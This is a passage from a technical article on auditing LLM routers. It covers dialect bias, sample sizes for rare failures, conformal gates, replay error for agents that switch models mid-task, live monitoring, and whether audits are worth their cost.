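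A router can also treat people who write in the same language differently. In *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing*, Koul (2026) compared 37,704 sentences by learners of English with corrected versions of the same sentences. A router that measured difficulty by length sent the learner's version to a weaker model than the corrected version 1,272 times, and to a stronger one 474 times. People who leave out small words write shorter sentences, which the router rates as easier.

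Koul's results also show how an auditor could wrongly blame a router for a model's lower accuracy in some dialects. Claude answered 60.2% of a set of questions correctly in standard English, 52.3% in African American English and 48.4% in Indian English, with no router involved. Koul found no significant further loss of accuracy from the router's choices, but the questions were short and similar in length, which may have hidden one. To separate the two causes, an auditor can send every version of each question directly to each model, then through the router.

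Unfamiliar requests need their own test, because a random sample of past traffic contains mostly familiar ones. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) removed one family of tasks at a time from a nearest-neighbour router's records, then tested the router on that family. Most of a request's nearest neighbours came from a single other family, which was often a poor guide to the right model. The router scored 0.6615 on a combined measure of quality and cost, while a single model chosen from the training data scored 0.6618. Replacing the ordinary embedding with a language model's internal state raised the router's score to 0.7007, so designs differ in how well they handle unfamiliar requests.

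A router's accuracy depends partly on how unfamiliar the requests are. One router described in *LLM Router* (2026) lost 0.74 percentage points of accuracy when it moved from science questions to humanities and social science. It lost 11.43 points on a set of very hard exam questions after its developers removed all questions of that kind from training. An operator who expects customers to start sending contracts could train a copy of the router without any contracts, then test it on contracts.

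### How many requests a test needs

For rare and serious failures, the size of the sample determines how much an auditor can claim. If a router fails on a share p of requests, the chance of seeing no failures in n random requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 3,000 requests, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A single failure raises that limit to about 0.16%.

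Estimating a small group's failure rate from a random sample takes far more data. If a group sends 1% of the traffic, a random sample of 3,000 requests will contain about 30 from that group. If none of those 30 fail, the auditor can conclude only that the group's failure rate is probably below 9.5%. To get 3,000 requests from the group, the auditor needs about 300,000 random ones. Sampling the group directly takes far fewer requests, but it works only if the operator can identify the members' requests, which is easy when they write in Polish but hard when what they share is being in distress.

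Testing more groups raises the chance that luck misleads the auditor about at least one of them. An auditor who wants 95% confidence in the limits for 20 groups at once needs about 6,000 requests without a failure from each group, instead of the 3,000 needed for a single group. Requiring zero failures also rejects good routers. A router with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of handling 3,000 requests without a failure.

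### Gates that limit failures

An operator can also build a limit on failures into the router. Uddin and Bauer do this with a conformal gate. A small classifier scores how safe it would be to send each request to the cheap model. The gate's threshold is the lowest score at which a pessimistic estimate of the failure rate, calculated from graded examples, stays below the operator's limit. Requests that score at or above the threshold go to the cheap model, and the rest go to the expensive one.

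Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 20%, and 17 of the 100 graded requests above some score were failures. At 90% confidence, the upper bound on the true failure rate is 23%, so the gate has to be stricter. If 170 of 1,000 were failures, the upper bound would be about 19%, and the gate could use the original score.

On school maths problems, with a 30% limit on failures among requests sent to the cheap model, the gate sent that model 36.7% of requests, and 28.0% of those failed. A threshold tuned in the ordinary way sent 59.6%, and 31.7% of those failed, which exceeded the limit. The gate cut costs by 35%, compared with 58% for the ordinary threshold, because it sent fewer requests to the cheap model. These figures come from a single split of the data.

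The promise covers only the average over all requests sent to the cheap model, so the failure rate can be much higher for one subject. It also holds only while new requests resemble the graded ones. The lowest passing score may have passed by luck, as can happen when an operator chooses among routers. Uddin and Bauer checked that failures became rarer as the gate got stricter, which reduces this risk, and they mention a more careful search that doesn't depend on that pattern.

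Cascades need an error limit for the whole system. If each of three stages may accept wrong answers on up to 5% of all requests, the cascade could deliver wrong answers on up to 15%. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) points out that earlier guarantees do not show how separate checks on each stage can protect the whole system.

### Why replay can misjudge agents

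Auditing a one-shot router takes little compute because the auditor can run each model once on the test requests and replay the stored answers. This works because the router's choice doesn't change the request. When a router can switch models mid-task, the new model's actions change what happens next, so the stored answers no longer apply.

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured the problem on coding tasks with a smaller and a larger model. Gonuguntla interrupted runs partway through, restored the files to their state at that point, and had the other model continue. As a control, the original model continued from the same point. After an early switch, the next action differed from the original run in 74% to 77% of cases, compared with 6% to 35% when the model stayed the same.

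Gonuguntla then tested a simple replay method, which assumes that a model brought in halfway through a task will succeed if it succeeded when it did the whole task alone. In five cases, either the replay predicted success or the live run succeeded, and the replay's prediction was wrong in all five. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of them.

Five cases are too few to show how often replay misleads, and these models solved at most 3% of the tasks. The evidence that the runs diverge is much stronger because it comes from hundreds of them. An operator can still use replay to find obvious faults in an orchestrator, but should base the decision to release it on live runs.

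### Monitoring live traffic

In *RouteNLP*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) describe an eight-week trial of their own router at a company's customer service division, with about 5,000 requests a day. The router was a cascade with conformal thresholds, meant to accept inadequate answers on no more than 5% of requests. The rate was 4.8% in the live trial, with weekly recalibration, and 8.1% in a separate test on a new subject area. The trial also revealed two kinds of difficult request that the benchmark had missed: scanned documents with garbled text and messages that referred to earlier parts of a conversation.

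Two experts reviewed 500 random answers from the trial and judged 13 of them (2.6%) unacceptable, compared with a baseline of 1.8%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 4.4%. The review is good evidence against a severe drop in quality, but it can't show whether the router made answers slightly worse.

Ordinary logs record only the chosen model's results. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (Lee and Wong, 2026) proposes shadow audits, which send a random share of live requests to every model in the pool but show the user only the routed answer. If every model's results get worse, the requests have probably become harder. If another model would have done better, the router is at fault or its records are out of date. Lee and Wong tested this only in a simulation, where they audited 28% of requests, more than most operators would pay for. Models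 run only for the audit also must not be able to send emails or change customers' files.

A smaller sample can still catch a large change. Suppose an operator with 5,000 requests a day grades 1% of the routed answers, or 350 a week, and the usual failure rate is 5%. An alarm set at 7.3% would go off by mistake in a few weeks out of a hundred. If the true rate rose to 8%, the alarm would go off in about two weeks out of three.

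Someone then has to act on the alarm. *SEAR* (2026) notes that evaluation results rarely feed into routing rules without custom engineering. Before launch, the operator should decide what number will trigger a response, who can switch off the router, and which model will take over. Staff can use the four-cause diagnosis described earlier to find the cause.

### Three levels of scrutiny

How much an auditor has to check depends on what the router can do. A frozen one-shot router needs the basic audit. A router that learns online also needs checks on how its updates affect its users, and an orchestrator needs live tests of its whole behaviour.

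| | Frozen one-shot router | Router that learns online | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before launch | Stored answers to fresh requests | Also a trial of the updates on simulated traffic | Live runs in an isolated copy of the product |
| Material to inspect | Labels, objective and cost weight | Also the reward, the exploration rule and every version tried | Also its instructions to other models and complete logs of its runs |
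| Checks in use | Graded samples and shadow audits | Also a frozen copy and a group of users with random routing | Also limits on calls, spending and tools |
| When to test again | After a change to the models, settings or traffic | Also on a fixed schedule | After any change to its models, tools or reward |

*Lodestar* (2026) gives another reason to keep checking after launch. Once a predictor trained on old records controlled the routing, its choices changed the conditions it was predicting, and its forecasts became far too optimistic. That router chose among servers by speed, and a server slows down as it gets more requests. A router that chooses among models may be less affected.

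Some products fall between these levels. A frozen router that picks a model at every step of a coding session needs live runs, even though it writes no instructions. An orchestrator that keeps learning from its users needs the checks in both of the last two columns. When the stakes are high, an audit at any level needs a stricter standard and a larger sample.

### Whether auditing costs more than routing saves

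For some services, all this auditing would cost more than the router saves. If a router saves one cent per request and a qualified person charges $2 to grade an answer, grading 3,000 answers costs $6,000, which the router saves over 600,000 requests. A service with ten million requests a day recovers that in under an hour and a half, while one with 5,000 a day needs four months. Grading 6,000 answers for each of 20 groups would cost $240,000, which the large service would recover in about two and a half days and the small one in about 13 years.

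Operators can reduce the amount of grading an audit requires. To check whether a router does worse than a particular model, graders need to look only at requests the router would send to a different model. The operator can also reuse one set of graded answers to test every frozen one-shot candidate, but testing more routers on the same set makes it more likely that one passes by luck.

Whether an audit is worth its price depends on the cost of failures as well as the cost of running the models. Hu, Zhan and colleagues added invented penalties for broken standards to their serving costs. With a small penalty, the cheapest router that passed cost 22% less overall than MARC-P's choice. With a penalty 100 times larger, it cost 18 times as much. These totals leave out the cost of grading.

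A small service that can't afford an audit could use one model, which also needs testing but can't send a request to the wrong model. Guo and colleagues say their system offers little benefit below 100 requests a day, or where more than 3% unacceptable answers would be intolerable unless a person checked each one. The service could also route only requests where a mistake does little harm, such as spelling corrections, and send everything else to a strong model. A failure rate of 1% may be acceptable for these low-harm requests, and 300 graded answers without a failure would be enough to support that rate, at a cost of $600.
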